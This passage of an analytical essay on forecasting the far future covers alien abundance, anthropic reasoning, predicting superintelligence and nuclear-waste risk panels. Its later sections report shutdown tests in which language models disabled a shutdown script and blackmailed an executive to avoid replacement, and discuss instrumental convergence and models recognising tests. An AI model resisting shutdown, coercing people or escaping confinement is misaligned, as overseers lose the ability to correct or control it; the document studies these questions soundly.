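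Spiegel and Turner prefer to treat every order of magnitude of λ, the rate at which life starts, as equally likely. If λ ranges from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, their optimistic assumptions give a 12% chance that it is below one per billion years. If we extend the range down to 10⁻²² per billion years, at which life would start roughly once in the observable universe, we calculate that the chance rises to more than a third. No one has found a reason to end the range at any particular point.

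Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown too. Suppose that life and intelligence both usually take much longer than the *T* = 5.3 billion years for which the Earth can support creatures like us, but that both happened to fit. Then every pair of dates that fits is equally likely, and the probability of dates like ours is 2*t*²/*T*², where *t* is the time by which life had left its first known trace. If life starts quickly, only the date of intelligence is left to chance, and the probability is *t*/*T*. The odds in favour of a quick start are therefore

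$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2} = \frac{T}{2t}$$

These are minimum odds, because they rise if intelligence evolves faster. They also rise as researchers find older signs of life. The last row comes from an update, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), which uses a recent estimate of when the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived.

| Earliest sign of life | Age in years | *t* in years | Odds of a quick start |
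|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils | 3.47 billion | 940 million | 2.8 : 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 billion | 300 million | 8.7 : 1 |
| Last common ancestor, from genetic dating | 4.2 billion | 200 million | 13 : 1 |

Statisticians often call evidence strong when it reaches 10 to 1. Kipping warns that the new date may not stand up to scrutiny, and that life could be rare even if it starts quickly in the right conditions, because those conditions could be rare. The conclusion also depends on a person's prior, although the odds don't, so someone who began by thinking a slow start a thousand times more likely than a quick one should still think a slow start about 77 times more likely. For intelligence, Kipping's 2020 analysis gives odds of only 3 to 2 that it would rarely evolve again if we reran the Earth's history.

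Some researchers don't accept that our existence weakens the evidence at all. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should judge the probabilities as they stood before life began, when the Earth was just another lifeless planet of its kind. On that view, the fact that life started here is strong evidence that it starts easily. But if life had failed to start here, nobody could have collected the evidence, and imagining ourselves in the distant past doesn't change that. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude more cautiously that life could have started early here and still be very rare.

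A second origin of life would be far better evidence, because our existence guaranteed only that we would find life on our own planet. Spiegel and Turner show that finding life on Mars, or a microbe on Earth unrelated to all other known life, would make very low values of λ much less likely, provided the new life hadn't travelled from one planet to the other.

### Hanson's expansionist civilisations

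Even very rare aliens could affect our future if they spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed in all directions, visibly change the space they occupy, and give it up only to other grabby civilisations.

Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Many biologists and astronomers think that evolution had to pass several "hard steps" to produce us, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of around 2,000, so we might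 expect nearly all advanced life to appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" suggests that we appeared early because there is a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, no species can arise in empty space after that, so any species that sees an empty sky must have arisen before the deadline. The paper's model needs three numbers, each estimated from a different observation.

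| Number | Observation used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time | The timing of major events in the Earth's history | About the sixth power of time, plausibly the third to the twelfth |
| How often grabby civilisations arise | Humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Uncertain by a factor of about two |
| How fast they expand | We see no alien territory in the sky | Probably more than half the speed of light |

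The first estimate relies on how hard steps are spaced in time. On the rare planets that complete them all in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left over is about as long as the gap between steps. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.4 billion. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 gaps, or about four steps, because the time left over counts as a gap. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which by the same reasoning suggests about 12 steps. Hanson and colleagues choose six as a cautious middle value, after allowing for other corrections.

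"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. It also assumes that we have some chance of becoming grabby ourselves, though not that we will.

In the grabby civilisations model, these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would probably see their territories, many of which would look larger than the full moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light from their borders. They have then already taken over most places from which anyone could see them, and no other observers are left there. We should therefore expect an empty sky if they spread this fast.

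With these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Given the density of galaxies they use, we calculate that the civilisations would originate roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants could meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Soares's informal estimates, a nearest alien home more than 100 million light-years away and a meeting hundreds of millions of years from now, are consistent with these figures. But this agreement adds little support if both estimates rely on humans having appeared early.

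The model also makes detecting a signal look unlikely. Suppose there are *R* quiet civilisations for every one that becomes grabby, and each quiet one lasts a million years. With the sixth power, *R* must be above ten million before we should expect even one other civilisation to be active in our galaxy now. At that ratio, a civilisation like ours has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of becoming grabby. Someone who hopes that humans will settle the universe therefore has reason to doubt that anyone nearby is transmitting.

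### Looking for engineering in other galaxies

A civilisation that captured most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as heat, making the galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. In 2015 the Ĝ survey published a search of about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, and that only a few of the galaxies were compatible with more than 50%.

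If such engineering appeared independently in one of every 33,000 galaxies, a survey of 100,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. We can therefore be fairly confident that it is rarer than that, at least among galaxies like those surveyed. But galaxies are not independent if civilisations spread between them. A settled galaxy would usually have settled neighbours, so thousands of untouched galaxies in one region may provide little more evidence than a single galaxy would.

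The survey could also have missed many civilisations that are harder to see. One that used 5% of its galaxy's starlight, for example, would not have met either threshold. To update on the survey, Sandberg and colleagues therefore had to assume a 50% chance that galaxy-wide engineering is possible at all and a 1% chance that any given civilisation achieves it. The rise from 38% to 54% in the probability that we are alone in the observable universe depends on these assumptions. Someone who thought such engineering impossible would have no reason to change their estimate.

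The survey also doesn't help much in deciding between Hanson's aliens and no aliens. If grabby civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, we should expect to see nothing until shortly before they arrive, but if they expand at a tenth of that speed, we should have seen them already. So the survey counts against slow, conspicuous expansion. Hanson and colleagues add that grabby civilisations may change their territory too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, we can't infer their speed from the empty sky, and astronomers could look for large circular borders where one territory meets another.

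Aliens may also be hiding. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that species which advertise themselves tend to be wiped out, or that intelligent species fear this and keep quiet. Either idea would explain the silence, but both face the same difficulty as the theory that civilisations destroy themselves. If thousands of civilisations had arisen nearby, a single careless one could give itself away, so the pressure to hide would have to work on almost all of them.

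### Should we be surprised to exist?

Several of these arguments depend on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers disagree about. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers like you that it predicts. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist.

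Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to contain one civilisation or a thousand, all the same size and much like ours. Under self-indication, the odds in favour of a thousand become 1,000 to 1, so you should be 99.9% sure of it without any astronomical evidence. Under self-sampling, you should stay at 50%, because you were bound to find yourself in some civilisation either way.

Suppose you think it equally likely that 100 billion or 10 trillion humans will ever live. About 50 billion people were born before you. A person picked at random from all humans would be 100 times more likely to have your place in the birth order if the total were 100 billion than if it were 10 trillion. Self-sampling therefore makes you 99% sure of the smaller total, which is known as the Doomsday argument. Self-indication favours the larger total by 100 to 1 because it includes 100 times as many people,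 and this exactly cancels the effect of self-sampling.

| Question | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Are there a thousand civilisations, or just one? | 99.9% for a thousand | 50% for each |
| Will there be 100 billion humans, or 10 trillion? | 50% for each | 99% for 100 billion |

Each rule therefore has a consequence that many people find absurd. Self-indication lets us conclude that the universe is crowded without any astronomical evidence, and self-sampling lets us predict an early end to humanity just from our place in the order of human births.

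Brewer and colleagues defend a version of self-sampling. They consider a case where the chance of life at each suitable site could be of any order of magnitude. Under a rival method that resembles self-indication, a person who knew only that she existed would conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that life starts at more than one site in a thousand. They consider this unreasonable. Under their own method, she learns only that the chance isn't so low that the universe would probably contain no observers. They accept the Doomsday argument, but point out that it is weak evidence, which better information about the future could easily outweigh.

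Self-sampling also needs a reference class, the group from which you imagine being picked. It could be all humans, all intelligent beings or all conscious animals. Critics say the answer depends on which group you choose. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough to cover the question, because a larger group only adds information about a further proportion. They support this with examples and leave the full theory for later work.

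The dispute matters for Hanson's model because, as he and his colleagues note, self-indication favours higher values of *R*, the number of quiet civilisations for each grabby one, in direct proportion to *R*. Suppose we start out thinking *R* is equally likely to be a thousand or ten million. Self-indication then makes ten million 10,000 times more likely than a thousand, without any new evidence from telescopes. We would have some hope of finding another civilisation in our galaxy, but almost none of settling the universe ourselves.

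### Objections to Hanson's model

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. On this account, each major development had to wait until the Earth's surface was suitable for it, and intelligent life may be the likely result of a planet and its organisms changing together. If this is right, the Earth's history doesn't show that the chance of advanced life rises with the sixth power of time. Planets that last for trillions of years would lose most of their supposed advantage, and it would be less surprising that we came early. Aliens like us would also be more common than hard steps imply, so it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of them.

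Our early arrival would also be less puzzling if small, long-lived stars couldn't support advanced life. Their planets may suffer from violent flares or lose their atmospheres. We orbit a larger star, which Brewer and colleagues regard as modest evidence against theories that place most life around small ones. Hanson and colleagues answer that life might develop in many ways, for instance on planets covered by oceans, where most of these problems matter less. They also calculate that even if no planet stayed habitable longer than the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime, six hard steps would still put us among the earliest 11% or so of advanced life. That is a much weaker reason to believe in grabby aliens than being in the earliest 1%, because a one-in-nine coincidence needs little explanation.

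One can also question whether our date is typical. Hanson and colleagues treat it as a random pick from the starting dates of civilisations. Brewer and colleagues, discussing which stars have life, argue that we should think of ourselves as picked from individuals. A civilisation with a trillion members would then count a thousand times as much as one with a billion. If the size of civilisations changes over cosmic time, our date could be typical for individuals but not for civilisations. The estimate of how often grabby civilisations arise would then be wrong.

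Hanson and colleagues call the model "plausibly over-simplified". It assumes that all civilisations expand at the same speed and never stop. Its estimates are also conditional on grabby civilisations existing, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39–85% chance that we are alone. Someone could consistently think that we are probably alone and that, if we aren't, we will meet another civilisation in about a billion years.

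### Where aliens are and what they are like

Evidence about how many alien civilisations exist and how far away they are can constrain a far-future forecast, even when that evidence is disputed. Soares gives 4 to 1 odds that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower humans who never built superintelligence. That requires at least an 80% chance that someone is out there and can reach us. A reader who accepts even the lowest of Sandberg's updated figures, a 39% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, can put that chance at 61% at most, unless new civilisations arise later and close enough to reach us. Such a reader should lower Soares's odds, though one convinced by Hanson's explanation of why we are early can keep them.

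No observation so far similarly constrains forecasts of what aliens would do with the universe. Hanson's model has a parameter for how fast civilisations spread but none for their motives. He and his colleagues say that individual motives are mostly irrelevant because the civilisations that expand end up with the territory. Creatures with very different goals could all have reasons to expand, so we couldn't infer their goals even from a confirmed sighting. For example, an infrared survey would record the same heat from a galaxy full of happy people as from one full of unconscious machines making molecular squiggles.

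Soares thinks that if an alien species controlled our part of the universe, the result would be eight times as likely to be Pretty Good as to be a Weak Dystopia. Detecting ten grabby civilisations, or detecting none for another century, would give us little reason to change that ratio. It depends on a theory of how evolution shapes what minds want, and we know of only one evolved technological species on which to test that theory.

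## Can we predict what a superintelligent agent would do?

People can study the process that would produce a superintelligence on Earth, so we might hope to predict what it would do better than we can predict aliens, whose goals telescopes can't show us. Some writers think predicting a superintelligence is hopeless, because nobody can foresee the choices of a mind much better than their own.

### Vinge's wall

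In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity, a point at which we have to discard our models. In his account, science fiction writers felt the problem first. They had once set their strangest futures millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner, at what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

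Vinge ran into this problem himself when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In his recollection, quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He didn't think speed was the main difficulty in predicting a superintelligence. It might differ from us as we differ from dogs, so that we couldn't follow its reasoning even if it slowed down. This goes further than Popper's point that we can't know a discovery before somebody makes it.

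But Vinge makes several predictions about what lies behind his own wall. He expects progress to become much faster, and he expects attempts to lock up a superhuman mind to fail. To support the second prediction, he asks you to imagine being confined to your house by people who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over several years of your own time, you could surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would lead them to set you free. His argument doesn't depend on knowing what the advice would be.

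### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky bases his reply on predictions of this kind. He accepts that we can't predict a better chess player's moves, since anyone who could predict them could play equally well by making them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it then means to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief affects only the result he expects, which is that Kasparov will probably win.

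He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea which way the friend will turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if they had started from a different house and taken a different route.

Someone can know more about how a process will end than about any of its steps. Arbital explains how with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Suppose that in every position you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has found something you missed, whereas you assume the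 same move by RandomBlue is a blunder. Your expectations differ because you know that Deep Blue selects moves that lead to a win, and your list of probabilities doesn't contain that information.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is good, and it shows where our confidence comes from. We trust the thermostat because we know how it works, and we trust Kasparov, as the commenter says, because of his record.

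### Goals, rules and skill

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his prediction relies on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and on believing that the friend drives well enough and knows the city. In chess we also know the rules. With a future superintelligence, we would know the goal, the ability and the rules to very different degrees.

| What we need to know | Chess program | Future superintelligence |
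|---|---|---|
| Its goal | To win the game | Unknown, and perhaps unlike anything its makers intended |
| The rules it acts under | Short and complete | The laws of physics, as far as we know them |
| Its skill | Measured over many games | Great by definition, but nobody has measured what it could achieve against opposition |

To predict what a superintelligent agent would do, we most need to know its goal. Suppose you face a brilliant player who is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose. If he gets what he wants 99% of the time, the probability that he wins is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50%, and it stays at 50% even if he becomes more brilliant. Similarly, we can predict that a superintelligence will get what it wants, but we can't use this to predict the state of the universe without knowing what it wants.

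Rules limit what a clever opponent can try. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't upset the board. In the wider world, nobody has a complete list of possible actions. Physics rules out some things, such as getting energy from nowhere, but we can't tell from physics which weaknesses a superintelligence could find in our software or institutions.

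Some results are also beyond anyone's skill. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that after 12 bounces, an atom-sized error in a pinball's position grows to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. More intelligence would hardly help anyone predict the ball's path further. A good player can still keep the ball in play by correcting its course with the flippers, so what an agent can achieve depends on how often it can intervene.

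### How big a head start is enough?

People have more factories, weapons and money than any new AI system would start with. A superintelligence would therefore resemble a strong chess player who starts without some of his pieces. We can use chess programs to test how well people can predict the outcome of such games.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

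$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500, which gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.3%. It then estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 points, and that AlphaZero without its queen would play at only about 1,500. A grandmaster should then crush it. The post concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

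Since then, people have played many such games against Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), its handicap versions had played over a million games by December 2025 and were beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games while playing without a rook. In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, a human needed to be almost as strong as an international master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2,400, to break even against Leela without its queen. If Leela without its queen really played at 1,500, someone rated 2,300 should have scored 99%.

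Another challenge gave Leela a knight in place of its queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, which corresponds to a lead of about 315 rating points. The organiser then gave the humans more time, but titled players still played more than 400 games over several days before somebody won the prize.

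The post's conclusion could still be right, since a grandmaster should still beat Leela without its queen, and blitz favours the machine by giving humans so little time to think. But a careful estimate of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome was wrong by several hundred points, even though the rules of chess are completely known. Players discovered the error by playing and could then correct it. Nobody knows how much humanity's head start over a superintelligence is worth, and we may not get the chance to correct a wrong estimate.

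Chess may also be a poor guide because it is fairly simple. According to the forum post, AlphaZero mostly plays openings that humans have used for centuries, and experts can understand most of its moves. A commenter replied that we should look at the trend from noughts and crosses to chess to Go. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence has no advantage over a sensible child, but richer games leave more room for strategies that humans haven't found, and the real world is richer than any of these games.

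### Instrumental convergence

We might be able to predict a superintelligence's methods without knowing its goals. Suppose we found a giant alien machine. Arbital suggests that we could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way of moving energy, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. Similarly, agents with very different goals may all find the same few things useful. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known advocates are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). The argument has four steps.

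1. The system has a goal for how the world should be, and it chooses actions by how much they advance that goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. The system is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. So it will protect itself, protect its goal and gather resources, unless it has a stronger reason not to.

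The least obvious claim is that an agent would try to keep the same goal. If someone offered a devoted father a pill that would make him stop caring about his children and feel perfectly happy about it, he would refuse, because he judges the offer by what he cares about now. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would have a similar reason to resist a change to that goal, since fewer paperclips would result.

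To show that none of this depends on feelings or a will to live, Soares imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that survives will be one in which something has built paperclip factories and defended them. The machine doesn't think, but anyone watching that history would see what looked like planning and self-defence.

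The argument is fairly strong for a system that fits the first step, but we can't assume that a future AI will. It might have no lasting goal, or one it can achieve with little work. A machine whose only goal is to bring you one cup of coffee has a reason to stay switched on until you get it, but little reason to conquer the world. The second step also implies only that more resources help. Whether the system seizes them or trades for them depends on how much stronger it is than everyone else.

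What a superintelligent agent would "usually" do also depends on how likely it is to have each possible goal. Suppose an AI can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. Keeping options open is therefore useful for most goals picked at random, but developers don't pick goals that way. If they succeeded in training a system to want to shut down when asked, it would do so however many other outcomes were available. If they tried and failed, we would have to know how such training tends to fail to predict what the system would do.

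The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined randomly chosen desires more rigorously in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents would be biased towards keeping their desires, keeping their options open and leaving less to chance, but found no bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

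If instrumental convergence holds, a misaligned superintelligence would probably take control and keep it, which makes a good future for humans unlikely. But it could gather resources to make molecular squiggles or to create billions of suffering minds, so we can't use the argument to divide the remaining probability between Soares's Meh and Dystopia bins.

### The argument from selection

Bacteria behave as if they valued survival because the lineages that were bad at surviving have disappeared. The same could happen to AI systems. If there are many of them, and they differ and pass their traits on to their copies, those that are better at acquiring computers and money and avoiding deletion will become more common. We could then expect self-preservation and resource gathering without assuming that any of them started with a long-term goal. Hanson reasons the same way about alien civilisations,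 saying that the ones that expand end up with the territory.

But what evolves depends on who or what does the selecting. Sheep have become more docile because farmers have bred them for thousands of years. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, a system does best by being useful to them, or by seeming to be. The possibility that a system only seems useful is worrying, because people can only select against bad behaviour they notice.

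Soares thinks selection works differently for AI. Evolution favours whatever survives and multiplies, he says, whereas developers train AI systems to do well at tasks the developers choose. He uses this difference to argue that an AI's values will overlap less with ours than an alien's would. But it also means the argument from selection applies better to aliens than to the first superintelligence. If that superintelligence took control early and had no rivals, it would face little further selection.

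### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested ideas

Both arguments are abstractions that keep a few features of a real system, such as goals, copies and resources, and leave out nearly everything else. In a 2008 debate on their shared blog, Hanson told Yudkowsky that untested abstractions deserve little trust. He argued that new theories about how AI will develop are easy to invent, so we should prefer ideas that many researchers have already compared with data.

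Hanson preferred ideas from economics. He grouped the arrival of human brains, farming and industry as times when growth suddenly sped up, and used them to think about what AI might do. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting self-improving AI in the same group as farming very nearly assumes the conclusion. Hanson replied that he was using concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, rather than an arbitrary list of past events.

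In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situations were similar enough to AI to support a forecast, and that people tend to pick their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He wanted to reason from underlying causes instead of past cases. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he illustrates the difference with two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can say that other humans have died after drinking it, or that hemlock contains a chemical that will disrupt the connection between his nerves and muscles, which we could work out even if we had never seen anyone drink it.

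Unlike the first method, the second can handle cases with no precedent. But biochemists can use it only because they have studied a great many organic molecules, as Yudkowsky himself says, so his example supports Hanson's demand for testing at least as much as it supports his own view. One commenter rightly asked how much we know about the underlying mechanics of what we are analysing.

A calculation of our own shows how much can depend on an untested detail. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years, and that this takes engineers two years of thinking. Now replace the engineers with AI systems that run on the chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

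$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

so in theory chips would exceed any speed within four years. But suppose that one of the original two years goes on building a factory, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, never less than one, and only two of them fit into the same four years. Both calculations reason from causes, and they differ in a single assumption.

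Yudkowsky was right that an old trend may break when its causes change, and Hanson's growth data can't show whether the causes will stay the same. But a causal story needs testing too, as Hanson rightly argued. He asked only for less confidence in new ideas that nobody has tested or that we are applying far from where we tested them. He has since repeated the point more generally, and *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes his advice to "vet your abstractions more", which he calls his main criticism of AI risk discussions.

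We might use Yudkowsky's record to decide how far to trust his judgement about deep causes. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that some dramatic and confident belief about technology seems to have guided his work at each stage of his career, and that his earlier predictions turned out worse than its author had realised. This is a reason not to adopt his probabilities just because they are his, but it doesn't show that his current arguments are wrong.

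### Easy and hard predictions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is hard to predict when someone will build a superintelligence or exactly how it would defeat us, but easy to predict that we would lose. This is the chess argument again, and it fits Yudkowsky's earlier refusal to put a date on AI.

The distinction is sound, but their title combines two predictions, that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity and that its goals would be incompatible with our survival. The chess argument supports only the first. If someone is 95% sure of the first and 60% sure of the second given the first (both figures are invented), they should be 57% sure that building it would kill everyone. More evidence that a superintelligence could beat us can raise that figure to at most 60%. To be much more confident than that, they need a theory of how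 training shapes goals.

Clara Collier's review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk* criticises it for relying on a very sudden jump in AI abilities without properly defending that assumption. The speed of the change affects what we can learn in advance. If AI improves gradually, researchers can test methods for shaping goals on systems only slightly weaker than the ones they are worried about. If it improves in one leap, they have to extrapolate from much weaker systems. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, though, since people can still fail to act on what they learn.

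### Evidence from existing AI systems

We have some evidence about superhuman skill, because we have observed programs that play chess far better than any human. The critic in the comments on Soares's essay therefore overstated the problem, at least for skill, by saying that we have nothing from which to build a model because nobody has observed a superintelligence. People can predict the result of a game with a chess program without predicting the moves. Chess programs also show that skill alone doesn't produce a drive for survival. A chess program doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it has no information about the world outside the board.

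In 2025, Palisade Research gave several language models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut them down. Some disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since a system can't finish its task once it is off. But researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped interfering when clearly instructed that the shutdown took priority. At least some of the behaviour may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

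Anthropic ran a different test in the same year. It put models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm, with messages showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models sometimes blackmailed him to prevent the replacement. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave them few other options, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

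In one version, the replacement would share the model's goals, according to the emails, and some models resorted to blackmail anyway. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on instrumental convergence, because an agent that only wanted to achieve its goal would have little reason to care whether it or an equally good successor did the work. The models may have misunderstood the emails or imitated the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

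Why the models resist affects what we should expect from much more capable systems. If they resist because it helps them finish their tasks, more capable models should see more opportunities to resist and be better at it. If they are copying stories, developers could reduce the behaviour by changing the training data, and it might have nothing to do with how a superintelligence would behave. Under either explanation, we would expect some models to resist in tests like these, so finding more examples won't do much to show which is right. It would be more useful to vary whether resistance helps with the task and see whether models resist more when it does.

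Developers also train models not to resist shutdown, which makes later tests harder to interpret. If a new model never interferes with a shutdown, the training may have changed its goals, or the model may have learned to recognise a test. A more capable system would be better at recognising tests, so a good result from one would be less reassuring.

The tests therefore now provide relevant evidence about whether AI systems resist being switched off. But they can't support a figure such as 90% for what a superintelligence would do. They also have no bearing on Soares's 90% about consciousness, because a system could disable a shutdown script whether it feared death or felt nothing.

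## Should such a belief be a single number, a range or no number at all?

If no experiment can support a figure such as 90% for what a superintelligence would do, people who must make decisions about the distant future can give a rough number, give a range, or refuse to give either. US regulators faced this choice in the 1990s, when they had to consider whether people thousands of years from now might accidentally dig into buried nuclear waste.

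### Two panels on nuclear waste

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for waste from the US nuclear weapons programme, 655 metres down in a bed of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required the Department of Energy to show that little radioactive material would escape within 10,000 years. Calculations suggested that undisturbed waste would stay in place for 50,000 years, so the main worry was that people who had forgotten it was there would disturb it.

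Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, describe how Sandia National Laboratories asked sixteen experts in the physical, social and political sciences about the risk of intrusion. The experts formed four teams, toured the site and received training in probability. They spent the next two months working out what kinds of society might live there in the future, and interviewers then asked them for numerical estimates.

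The Southwest Team divided possible futures by who controls the area and what happens to technology. It gave the United States a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping control over the long term. The table shows the team's average figures for the other 99.9%.

| Technology over 10,000 years | Chance of this pattern | Chance of a break-in, given the pattern | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
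| Advances steadily | 47.5% | 2% | 0.95% |
| Declines steadily | 8.75% | 11.3% | 0.99% |
| Declines and recovers | 43.75% | 13.8% | 6.03% |

The total is about 8%, mostly from the last row, where people forget about the waste and later regain the ability to drill. The team thought that if technology kept advancing, people would almost certainly be able to make the waste harmless.

The Washington A Team based its futures on how much people want to take out of the ground. On average, its members gave a break-in a 10% chance if society recycles and has a stable population, and an 85% chance if demand for resources grows rapidly. Their answers imply an overall probability of about 41%, five times the Southwest Team's figure. On one question, about wells for pumping waste underground, the answers of three Boston Team members came to 1%, 29% and 82%. The three had sent their answers by letter without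 giving reasons, and Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these answers than in the team's others.

Hora and colleagues didn't average the teams' results, because the teams had defined break-ins differently. They thought the descriptions of possible futures might be more valuable than the numbers. But they argued that any assessment like this depends on somebody's judgement, and that collecting the judgements openly is better than leaving them hidden in the analysis.

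Showing how an estimate was calculated lets readers find mistakes. The Washington B Team's answers for the first 200 years imply a 34% chance that people will drill for gas in the area and a 20% chance that the government will fail to keep them away from the site. The chance of drilling at the site is therefore 6.8%. If people drill, the team expected an average of two wells per square mile, so the overall expected number is 0.136 wells per square mile. Hora and colleagues give 0.544, apparently because they multiplied by the 80% chance that the government keeps control instead of the 20% chance that it fails.

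The second panel considered a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1999), Congress told the agency in 1992 to seek advice from the National Academy of Sciences and to set standards consistent with it. A committee of the academy's National Research Council replied in 1995 with *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, which concluded that science couldn't support any prediction of the probability that people would break into the repository over 10,000 years. The committee wanted the repository's developers to combine their other results into a single estimate of risk that left out human intrusion. For intrusion, it proposed assuming that someone drills a hole through the waste and calculating how much harm this would do.

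The committee objected only to predicting what people would do. It thought scientists could assess how the rock at Yucca Mountain would behave over about the next million years.

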